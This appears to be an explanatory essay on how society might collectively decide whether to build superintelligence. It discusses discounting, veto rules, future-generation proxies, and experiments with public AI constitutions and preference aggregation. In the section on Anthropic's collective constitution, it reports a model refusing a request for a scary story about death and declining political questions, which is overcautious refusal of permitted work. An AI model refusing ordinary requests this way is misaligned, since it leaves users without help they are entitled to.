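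Another defence of discounting appeals to democracy. Living people care less about the distant future, and some economists, including Otto Eckstein and Stephen Marglin, have held that a government should act only on the preferences of people alive now. Others, including Frank Ramsey, Arthur Pigou and Amartya Sen, thought future generations should count as well. On Marglin's view, a government can still protect the future, but only as far as living people want it to.

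### If the future never ends

Suppose we count every generation's welfare equally instead of discounting that of later ones. We can then add up welfare across any finite number of generations. But if there are infinitely many, total welfare is infinite both in a world where everyone has a welfare of 1 and in a world where everyone has a welfare of 2, although the second is plainly better.

Any replacement for addition should respect two principles. Equal treatment means that swapping two generations' welfare leaves the world equally good. The Pareto principle means that raising one generation's welfare without lowering anyone else's makes the world better. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) examines rankings that are also continuous, meaning that tiny changes cannot cause a sudden jump in how good a world is.

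The clash appears in a world where the first generation has a welfare of 1 and all the others have 0. By equal treatment, the world is just as good if the second generation has the 1 instead, or the billionth. But the later that generation comes, the longer the world matches one in which everybody has 0. If worlds that match for longer and longer must get closer in value, then a world where one generation has 1 is no better than a world where everybody has 0, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Diamond proved that the clash remains even if two worlds count as close only when no generation's welfare differs much between them.

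In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that, even without continuity, no system for scoring worlds with numbers can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principle. They constructed one world for each number between 0 and 1, so that a higher number means infinitely many more generations are well off. Making one badly-off generation better off must raise a world's score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. The two principles together require the improved world to score below every world with a higher number, so the gaps never overlap. But there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for each to have its own gap on the number line, so the scoring system is impossible. Complete rankings that respect both principles do exist in theory, but mathematicians later proved that nobody can write one down explicitly.

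These theorems rule out any formula that treats all generations equally and always gives an answer, however many generations there turn out to be. They still allow simple addition if the human future is finite, which it probably is.

Chichilnisky's criterion demands less than equal treatment, requiring that neither the present nor the future be a dictator. The present is a dictator if a ranking ignores everything after some generation, and the future is a dictator if the ranking ignores any finite number of generations, however badly off they are. Chichilnisky (2010) explains in *Sustainable development* that discounting at any positive rate makes the present a dictator, because the combined weight of all later generations eventually becomes negligible. Judging a world by its long-run average makes the future a dictator, since a million miserable generations would make no difference.

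Her solution adds the two together:

value = discounted welfare of all generations + weight × welfare in the very long run

She proved that, given some regularity conditions, every continuous ranking that avoids both dictatorships has this form. Suppose that reckless development would give ten generations a welfare of 10 each and then end in extinction, which counts as 0, while restraint would give every generation 6 forever. If each generation gets 30% less weight than the one before (about 1.2% a year), recklessness has a discounted average of 9.7 and a long-run value of 0, while restraint has 6 for both. Restraint ranks higher if the long-run value gets more than 38% of the total weight. The two conditions don't determine that weight, so people would have to argue about it, much as they argue about discount rates.

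The criterion also has a practical defect. Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource conservation across generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky model*, note that it has no best plan in a standard model of economic growth. If society must eventually start saving, the very long run looks the same whether it starts in ten years or eleven, so it always gains by consuming more for one more year first. If it always does so, it never saves. The defect is less severe for superintelligence, because each year that humanity postpones caution and runs a dangerous system lowers the chance that there will be a long run.

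### A pause that the group later cancels

Even if we count only living people, they discount the future at different rates, and averaging those rates creates a problem for any plan to pause later. Suppose two equal blocs expect developers to have a working superintelligence in five years. Launching it immediately would be worth 10 to everyone, and launching it after a year of testing would be worth 14. The patient bloc multiplies welfare by 0.9 for each year of delay, and the impatient bloc multiplies it by 0.5.

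Today, the total value of launching without a pause is 10 × (0.9^5 + 0.5^5), or about 6.2, and that of pausing to test is 14 × (0.9^6 + 0.5^6), or about 7.7, so the group plans to pause. Five years later, launching is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and pausing is worth 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6, so the group launches.

Neither the patient bloc, which wants to wait, nor the impatient bloc, which does not, has changed its mind. But five years before the date, the impatient bloc hardly cares what happens, so the patient bloc's preference decides the matter. When the date arrives, the impatient bloc cares as much as anyone.

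In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved that this difficulty is general. If members discount at different rates, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship produces inconsistent choices over time. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because it produces cycles unless the options are severely restricted. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount rates. Three-quarters of the choosers favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

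A group that promises to pause once a system exists is thus most likely to break that promise when the pause should begin. That weakens Bostrom's later advice to develop quickly and deploy slowly, which depends on such a pause. A group that foresees this can bind itself in advance, for instance by making a pause the default and requiring a supermajority to end it early.

Whether the group *should* bind itself is less clear. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates two properties that tend to be confused. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today remains best later. Time invariance means that the group judges a choice the same way whenever the choice arises. A group can be time consistent without being time invariant if it decides at its founding how much influence each member will have later. In the example, the group would keep its promise, but on launch day the impatient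 bloc would have only 5% of the influence. Its members could reasonably ask why a calculation made five years earlier should leave them with so little say.

Feng and Ke offer another solution, which includes future generations. Under Jackson and Yariv's form of the Pareto principle, society must follow any preference shared by everyone *now alive*. Under Feng and Ke's, it must do so only when every individual in every generation shares that preference. Society can then discount at one constant rate and stay consistent without ignoring anyone.

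This requires society to be very patient. If people have sufficiently varied tastes and the time horizon is long enough, the social discount rate must be lower than the long-run rate of the most patient individual. Roughly, today's people give welfare in 2100 a reduced weight but the people of 2100 give it full weight, so a society that counts both groups' preferences must give it more weight than today's people do. Varied tastes prevent society from treating patient and impatient people as interchangeable, so it has to be more patient than even the most patient person. If everyone had the same tastes, it would only have to be more patient than the *least* patient person. Feng and Ke interpret their main result as support for a social discount rate near zero.

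The result is hard to apply to superintelligence. In the model, every generation has the same number of people, each person has exactly one child, and no decision can change who exists or whether anyone does. If building superintelligence leads to extinction, the later generations whose agreement the principle requires will never exist, so we cannot use the principle to judge whether their absence is a loss.

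### Speaking for the unborn

Some political theorists would give future people representatives with real power. Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for them, with environmental groups as the electorate. Critics object that the unborn could not vote a bad representative out. On superintelligence, people would also disagree about who the electorate should be. Campaigners against extinction and enthusiasts for settling the galaxy both claim to act in the interests of future people, and they might elect representatives with opposing views.

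Another proposal would let any third of legislators postpone a bill's final enactment until after the next election, or force a referendum on it, if they believed it could seriously harm future generations. Postponement suits an irreversible decision because it gives the public time to learn more. But the power applies only to decisions that need a new law. Where the law already allows companies to build superintelligence, a third of legislators could use the power to delay a ban.

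Several countries have tried guardians with weaker powers. Israel created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, whose head could examine any bill and give an opinion on it during committee deliberations, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports that the World Future Council, a campaigning foundation, argues that this amounted to an informal veto. The commission closed in 2006 after one term. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with an office of about 40 people, but a new law changed the post's status from January 2012, according to the sustainability project Converge. The ombudsman is now a deputy to a general human rights commissioner. In 2015, Wales instead placed a legal duty on 44 public bodies, including its own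 government. Two cases prove little, but Israel and Hungary suggest that guardians are vulnerable because the politicians they obstruct can abolish them, and future generations cannot defend them.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the European Union, has published a proposal for an independent commission that could trigger a referendum with votes weighted by age. Young voters would be a natural proxy for later generations on a slow problem such as climate change, but a worse one on superintelligence, because they could personally gain centuries of life from it.

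The best experimental evidence on proxies comes from Future Design, a Japanese research programme that asks living people to play the part of future ones. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) put 210 students into sequences of six three-person groups, with each group representing a generation. The first group could take either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Whenever a group took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. In some sequences, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups, but still shared in the group's own money.

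With such a negotiator, 21 of 35 groups (60%) made the sustainable choice, compared with 7 of 25 (28%) without one. The effect is large, but the sample is small. Groups without a negotiator chose sustainably more often when more of their members were generous by temperament, but temperament made no clear difference in groups with one. This suggests that a single appointed advocate can partly make up for selfish colleagues.

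The experiment leaves out two difficulties in deciding whether to build superintelligence. The later groups were students who would take part whatever the earlier groups chose, and everybody knew which option was better for those students. An advocate for the people of 2200 would have to guess whether they would want humanity to build superintelligence. The advocate would also face the non-identity problem in deciding whom to speak for, since the choice affects who will exist.

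Appointing an advocate may not be necessary. The RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) describes later experiments in which all three members of a group played future people and 85% of choices were sustainable. The result was the same when nobody played a future person but the group had to explain its decision to the next generation. A government could adopt the second method cheaply by publishing its reasons for building superintelligence or refusing to, addressed to the people who will live with the result.

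The town of Yahaba, with about 28,000 residents, has also used Future Design outside the laboratory, to draw up a plan for 2060. According to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the organisers formed four groups of five or six residents and asked two of the groups to deliberate as "the people of 2060". Their visions differed clearly from those of the two ordinary groups. Nobody can yet check which visions were closer to what people in 2060 will want.

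Giving future generations extra votes may work less well than having people speak for them. The same line of research tested a voting system that gives children votes. According to KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, some people who had supported a policy for future generations under ordinary voting switched to one for the current generation, perhaps because they thought the children's votes would take care of the future. If a mother switches her own vote this way and casts her child's vote for the future, the two votes cancel out, whereas under ordinary voting her household's only vote went to the future.

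## Should a minority be able to say no?

Advocates for future people can change the outcome of a vote on superintelligence, but the losing side still bears the risk. Some philosophers think no vote could justify imposing that risk on them. In their view, people have a right not to have others gamble with their lives, and a majority cannot waive that right for a minority.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to lift. The driver asks a family in the back seat whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They would of course refuse. Häggström complains that the head of an AI company, unlike the driver, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new system might endanger.

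The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of such rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes his starting point, that individuals have rights no person or group may violate. A majority is a group, so it has no more right than a company to kill an innocent person, though it is less clear whether it may *risk* killing one.

### Why nobody can veto every risk

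Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If everyone could refuse every risk, you could stop anyone from driving in your town, and your neighbours could stop you from heating your house with coal. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates". Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, concludes that an unqualified right to refuse risks would drastically restrict freedom.

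One solution is for the right not to apply when the risk is small enough. Nozick saw no principled way to set the limit. In the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum risk. In practice, according to Hansson, most proposals ignore risks of death below one in 100,000 or one in a million, and few go above one in 10,000 (0.01%). The median AI researcher's 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe is 500 times the highest of those limits. But Yann LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, so people who disagree about the odds will disagree about whether the right applies.

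A limit would also have to cover the whole series of gambles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

Hansson instead asks when the benefits to the person at risk are enough to override her right. A total benefit greater than the total risk is not enough, because a factory could then poison its neighbours for everyone else's profit. Requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict, since a stranger's driving does nothing for me. So Hansson allows people to exchange risks, as when I accept the risk from your car in return for your accepting the risk from mine. The final rule permits a risk only within an "equitable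 social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Building superintelligence doesn't look much like the exchange of risks among drivers, because a few companies would endanger billions of people who do nothing comparable to them. Still, if everyone received the resulting medicine, building it might be to most people's advantage, and Hansson's rule might allow it. The rule gives each person a claim to a fair share of the benefits, which is weaker than a veto. A person could object that the gamble is bad for her in particular, because she thinks the risk is higher than others do or doesn't want to live for centuries, but Hansson does not settle whose judgement would count.

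### How extinction differs from a road accident

Someone can accept the risk of road accidents and refuse a gamble with extinction without being inconsistent. Road accidents are so numerous that luck averages out, so if engineers expect seat belts to save 100 lives a year, the belts will save about that many. Hansson notes that no such averaging is possible with a nuclear war, and the same is true of extinction.

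Society can also avoid the risk from superintelligence more easily than the risk from transport. People could hardly live without transport, but they have always lived without superintelligence, so a veto on superintelligence alone would leave ordinary life as it is. An individual has less control over the risk from superintelligence, because she can reduce the danger from cars by staying away from busy roads but cannot move out of reach of an uncontrolled superintelligence.

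Finally, insurers can pay the victims of an accident, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Druzin and colleagues argue that a developer who goes ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility, but they concede that this may be moot if the system ended humanity.

These differences answer the objection that a veto on superintelligence would lead to vetoes on everything, but they do not show that each person should have a veto. Among eight billion people somebody would always use it, so a universal veto amounts to a ban. Häggström accepts this and concludes that informed consent, as doctors practise it, does not suit projects this large. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would protect the public from companies that never ask for its consent, but it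 would not protect a minority from the majority.

### Whose complaint is strongest?

The moral theory of contractualism seems better suited to protecting minorities. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection prevails, however many people have weaker ones. It is therefore wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

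Contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will get hurt. Johann Frick and other defenders of the *ex ante* view judge the risk before anyone knows who the victims are. They discount each person's complaint by how unlikely the injury is, and so allow flying. On the *ex post* view, which Endörfer defends, the future victims' complaints count in full. Flying is then wrong unless the victims can receive adequate compensation, which is impossible for anyone who dies.

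The ex post view is strict about aircraft, but it might not forbid gambling with extinction. Endörfer applies it in full only where harm is foreseeable, which he explains as a near certainty that at least one person will suffer it. In an extinction everybody dies together, so a 5% risk leaves a 95% chance that nobody is killed. The harm is then not foreseeable, and an ex post contractualist might discount it. Endörfer also offers another test, on which a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. Extinction passes this test easily, because 5% is hundreds of millions of times greater than 1/*n* when *n* is the world's population. The two tests agree about aircraft parts but disagree about superintelligence, so a contractualist would have to choose between them.

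The ex ante view could even favour building. Suppose a healthy woman objects to building because it would give her a 5% risk of death, while a dying man objects to not building because he would lose a 50% chance of a cure. His complaint is stronger, and because the view does not add complaints together, it would still outweigh hers if eight billion healthy people shared it. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the number of people with a complaint must matter at some point.

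Scanlon does let the number of people affected break ties between comparable harms. Endörfer gives the example of ambulances, which we allow to run red lights, although they occasionally kill someone, because they save more people than they kill. We would not let them run red lights to deliver medicine for a cold. By analogy, cures might justify the risk of superintelligence, but extra wealth could not.

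Counting deaths does not settle the matter either. A 5% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur from all causes in six and a half years. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, refusing to build it for less than six and a half years would lead to fewer expected deaths than building it, and refusing for longer would lead to more. However, most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would also kill every child.

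### Buying consent

Supporters of superintelligence could try to buy their opponents' consent. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and require near-unanimous approval. If a project is worth more than it costs, the costs can be divided so that everyone is better off. A unanimity rule therefore does not have to block good projects, as long as their supporters are willing to share the gains.

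People would have to be paid in advance for bearing a risk of extinction. If each person were paid $100,000 for a 1% risk of death, as US regulators' figures imply, compensating all of humanity would take $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year. Most people would accept far less, and many would regard the chance of a longer life as payment enough. But some believe that nobody may gamble with human survival at any price, and a rule of near-unanimity would overrule them.

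Unanimity can also conflict with individual rights, even over private matters. Suppose a superintelligence has made a single brain implant, which could go to a sceptic, to an enthusiast or to nobody. The sceptic would most like nobody to have it, but would rather take it herself than let the enthusiast have it. The enthusiast would most like the sceptic to have it, hoping to convert her, and would least like it to go unused.

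If people decide what goes into their own heads, "nobody" beats "the sceptic" because she would refuse it, and "the enthusiast" beats "nobody" because he wants it. But both prefer "the sceptic" to "the enthusiast", so every option loses to another.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this problem, now known as the liberal paradox, is general. If at least two people each have the final say over some pair of options, no rule can work for every combination of preferences and also respect the Pareto principle. One solution is to let people waive their rights by agreement, so that the sceptic takes the implant after all.

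Building superintelligence is a harder case because the decision affects everyone. If one person has a right to refuse the risk and another has a right to seek a cure it might provide, both claim the final say over the same decision.

### The people who would accept the gamble

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". A veto on building would leave people to die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, including people who would gladly have taken the risk. Denying them a cure may be wrong, even if it is also wrong to endanger people who refuse the risk.

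*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that, as far as its writers know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families and countrymen in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to speak for the sick. If pollsters asked them, some would surely say yes, but they could consent only for themselves, and the risk would still fall on everyone.

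A better reply distinguishes killing people from letting them die. A doctor may not expose an unwilling stranger to a 5% risk of death to cure a patient, even if the patient will otherwise die. The patient has a right not to be killed, but no right to be rescued whatever the burden on others. On this view, a woman who vetoes superintelligence does not kill the man it would have cured.

However, a ban does more than let people die, because it stops others from trying to save them. Someone who holds back a lifeguard has done more than fail to rescue the swimmer. Holding the lifeguard back would still be right if the rescue carried a 5% risk of drowning everyone on the beach, but not if that risk were one in a billion. The difference between killing and letting die therefore supports a veto when the risk to others is serious, but less strongly as the risk falls. People who think that only the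 number of deaths matters will reject this argument at any level of risk.

Nozick thought that people deserve compensation when a government disadvantages them by forbidding something merely risky. In return for a ban on superintelligence, the sick could reasonably ask for heavy spending on ordinary medical research, although this would do little for those who died before the research produced results.

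The default does not break the tie by itself, because somebody has to choose it. The Statement on Superintelligence defaults to not building, and American law has the opposite default. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has a reason to prefer the Statement's default, but the argument then rests on that moral difference rather than on the default.

### A veto in proportion to size

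A group's power to refuse could instead depend on its size. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto. As *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) explains, a given fraction of the voters should be able to veto the same fraction of the options. Suppose 100 people choose among the four main courses on superintelligence, from building as fast as possible to never building. Any course that more than 25 of them rank last is eliminated. Groups can also veto options that all their members rank near the bottom. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives, as *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) recounts.

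Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, adapt this idea to collective consent. An option has collective consent if no group has blocked it under the chosen rule. Several options can have it, or none, and someone else later chooses among those that do. Each voter ranks the options and also marks the ones she finds acceptable, because rankings alone can give perverse results. In one of their examples, all the options but one are acceptable to everybody except a single voter, yet Moulin's rule leaves only the remaining option, which nobody accepts.

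Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A decisively better option is available.

Under a threshold rule, society rejects options with low support and accepts every option that at least a fixed share of voters, such as half, find acceptable. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat voters alike, treat two options alike when each voter rates them the same, and never reject an option because it gained approval. But a threshold rule treats 40 people who mildly dislike building superintelligence the same as 40 who think it is the worst thing that could happen.

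Dong and colleagues compare options by majority vote to find decisively better ones. If everybody accepts some option, their method eliminates every option that somebody rejects. But no course of action on superintelligence is acceptable to everybody, and without such an option the method gives a minority little protection. If 60% of people accept only building superintelligence and 40% accept only not building it, the method eliminates not building it.

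The *Disapproval Veto Core* (DVC) protects minorities. It lets a group block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and the share of options they all prefer to it exceeds the share of voters outside the group. Dong and colleagues prove that the DVC blocks as little as a rule can while meeting four conditions. The main one is that a united minority facing a united majority can block its proportional share of the options. Another is that a group's power to block doesn't depend on how outsiders vote.

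The DVC can, however, accept an option that hardly anyone likes, if its opponents cannot agree on what would be better. The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* (AWVC) corrects this by comparing the size of the group with the number of people who accept the option. A group whose members all reject an option can block it if

group's size / number who accept the option > 1 − share of options the whole group prefers to it

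If fewer than half the voters accept an option, its opponents outnumber them, so the left side is greater than 1 and the option always fails. Small groups have only slightly more power than under the DVC. Even if everyone else approves, 10% of voters can block about 11% of the options, while 40% can block about 67%.

### How many people could block superintelligence?

Suppose a share *g* of the voters find building superintelligence unacceptable and rank it last among *m* options, while everyone else accepts it. This group prefers every other option to building, which is (*m* − 1)/*m* of the options. Under the DVC, the group can block building if (*m* − 1)/*m* > 1 − *g*, which means *g* > 1/*m*. Under the AWVC, the condition is *g*/(1 − *g*) > 1/*m*, which means *g* > 1/(*m* + 1).

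| Number of options | Share needed to block building under the DVC | Under the AWVC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over a half | Over a third |
| 3 | Over a third | Over a quarter |
| 10 | Over a tenth | Over an eleventh |

With only two options, the DVC gives a minority no protection. If 60% accept only building and the other 40% accept only not building, then building is the only option with consent.

Under the AWVC, neither option has consent. Opponents can block building and supporters can block not building, because 40/60 and 60/40 are both more than a half. This happens whenever both sides have more than a third of the voters, so the AWVC in effect requires a two-thirds majority for either decision here. Moulin showed that a proportional share is the most blocking power every group can have if some option must always survive. The AWVC gives groups more than that, so it must sometimes reject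 every option.

But humanity must either build superintelligence or not build it, so the outcome depends on the default. If the default is not to build, the 40% get their way, and if companies are free to build, the 60% do. The AWVC treats the two sides alike, so it cannot be used to settle whether refusing a risk should take priority over seeking a cure.

The table also shows that whoever writes the list of options can change a minority's power. If the list contains building and nine lengths of pause, just over 10% of voters can block building under the DVC. If it contains nine ways of building and never building, a 40% minority that rejects all nine ways can block only the three it likes least under the DVC. Under the AWVC it can block six, which still leaves three ways to build. Blocking all nine would take over 90% of voters under the DVC and over 47% under the AWVC.

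The problem remains if a continuous scale replaces the list, which Dong and colleagues also allow. Suppose people choose a launch date within the next 100 years, and just over a tenth of them always prefer a later date and find the early ones unacceptable. Under the DVC, they can block any launch in the first ten years. If the scale ran to 1,000 years, they could block any launch in the first 100.

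### The rules in practice

Dong and colleagues applied their rules to five datasets: 319 sets of rankings of AI answers from CoVal, 600 computer-generated elections, surveys from nine political elections, 60 cases based on people's views about who should receive a kidney, and 60 based on views about how self-driving cars should behave.

In all nine political elections, all 60 kidney cases and all 60 self-driving cases, the DVC accepted at least one option that fewer than half the voters approved. In the typical political election, only 4% of voters approved the least popular option it accepted. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases and 50 of the 319 CoVal cases, a simple majority threshold made the opposite error and accepted an option that some group could have blocked under the DVC.

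The AWVC made neither mistake, as the theorems guarantee. It also accepted about as many options as the majority threshold did, so protecting minorities left nearly as much choice. It might leave less for superintelligence, where the list of options could be short and the public sharply divided.

Dong and colleagues assume that voters answer honestly, but the AWVC can reward them for exaggerating. In the earlier example, 60 people prefer building and 40 prefer not building. If 27 of the 60 admit that they would also accept not building, then 67 people accept not building and 33 reject it. The 33 can no longer block it, because 33/67 is just under a half, while the 40 opponents can still block building. Not building becomes the only option with consent because some supporters of building were willing to compromise and none of its opponents were.

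## What have experiments with collective AI constitutions shown?

AI companies have already used the views of ordinary people to write rules for a working model, though not to decide whether to build one. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, produced the first collective constitution, a set of principles for a model's behaviour based on the public's statements and votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

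### From votes to a trained model

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, starts from a written list of principles. A model compares pairs of responses and judges which fits a principle better, and developers use those judgments to train the final model. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's constitution, and the company's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gives developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values.

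The organisers recruited 1,002 Americans who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that familiarity had submitted off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP's moderators removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant, which left 275.

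Polis then found two groups of people who had voted alike, with 708 and 386 members in the raw data. Each statement's score for group-aware consensus is the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765.

The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at about 0.72. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's.

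This process required more than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as "a kind of rule by the majority". To pass, a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller one would have had 82% support overall but still failed, with a score of 0.5.

However, a minority gets this protection only if Polis identifies it as a group. If 50 members of the smaller group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.87 and pass easily. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups, but 0.66 if there are four.

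### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on tests of language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful, and the difference in harmlessness was small and barely statistically significant. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view.

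The model that followed the American public's principles gave answers that were slightly *less* like the political opinions of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused to give opinions more often. People with strong political opinions can still want an impartial AI, so a model can follow their principles without reflecting their opinions.

Some principles had effects that voters may not have intended. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the model refused a request for a very scary story about death. Someone who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threatening machines rather than fiction.

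Since only the constitutions differed, they presumably caused the differences between the models. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate AI constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle.

### The organisers' choices

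Anthropic published a long list of the organisers' judgment calls. For example, they removed duplicate statements, partly because not every participant had seen what others had already proposed. Keeping the duplicates would have given popular ideas more weight in training, and the organisers said they were unsure whether removing them was right. They also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which Anthropic says was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

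Each choice is defensible, and publishing the choices lets others redo the analysis. But together they gave the organisers control over standing, measurement and aggregation, Baum's three issues.

The participants agreed to a surprising extent. For the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation might therefore transcend partisan divides. But agreeing that an AI should be honest is easier than deciding what it should do when honesty conflicts with kindness, and the experiment left such trade-offs to the model. The selection rule also excluded disputed statements, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution took no position on which should come first.

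### Asking about examples instead of principles

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey by OpenAI of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their rankings. They did not have to read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

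The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's partly because of that training. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different selection could have raised or lowered the figure.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company said changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules were less likely to succeed. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. This survey reached more countries than the 2023 experiment and could affect commercial products, but it gave participants less power. OpenAI treated their rankings as advice, whereas participants' votes in the 2023 experiment largely determined what went into the constitution.

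The same study asked people what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid. Participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results as a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version includes criteria that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects participants' dominant views.

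Scoring a response on the full version involves multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated at 5 on average. This favours strong feelings over the number of people who share them, and a different formula could rank the same responses differently.

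Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, including some from the original study. Individuals comparing two responses preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs, so a list of criteria can predict a group's average preferences fairly well even when it predicts individual members' preferences poorly.

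### The voting rule inside the training

Many AI models learn without a constitution, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The AI then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that researchers designed this method for one person's preferences, but companies almost always apply it to feedback from many people.

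When those people disagree, training a single reward model amounts to an election. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should therefore choose the voting rule deliberately, along with who gives feedback and in what form. They expect this to make AI systems fairer and more accurate, and to win them broader public support. They illustrate how much the rule can matter with 23 voters who rank three options:

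| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates C first, leaving A to beat B by 12 to 11. B wins under ranked pairs, which here breaks a Condorcet cycle by discarding the narrowest majority.

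Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers' standard training method ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model. This ranking favours responses that most people find tolerable over ones that some love and others hate, which can make a model bland.

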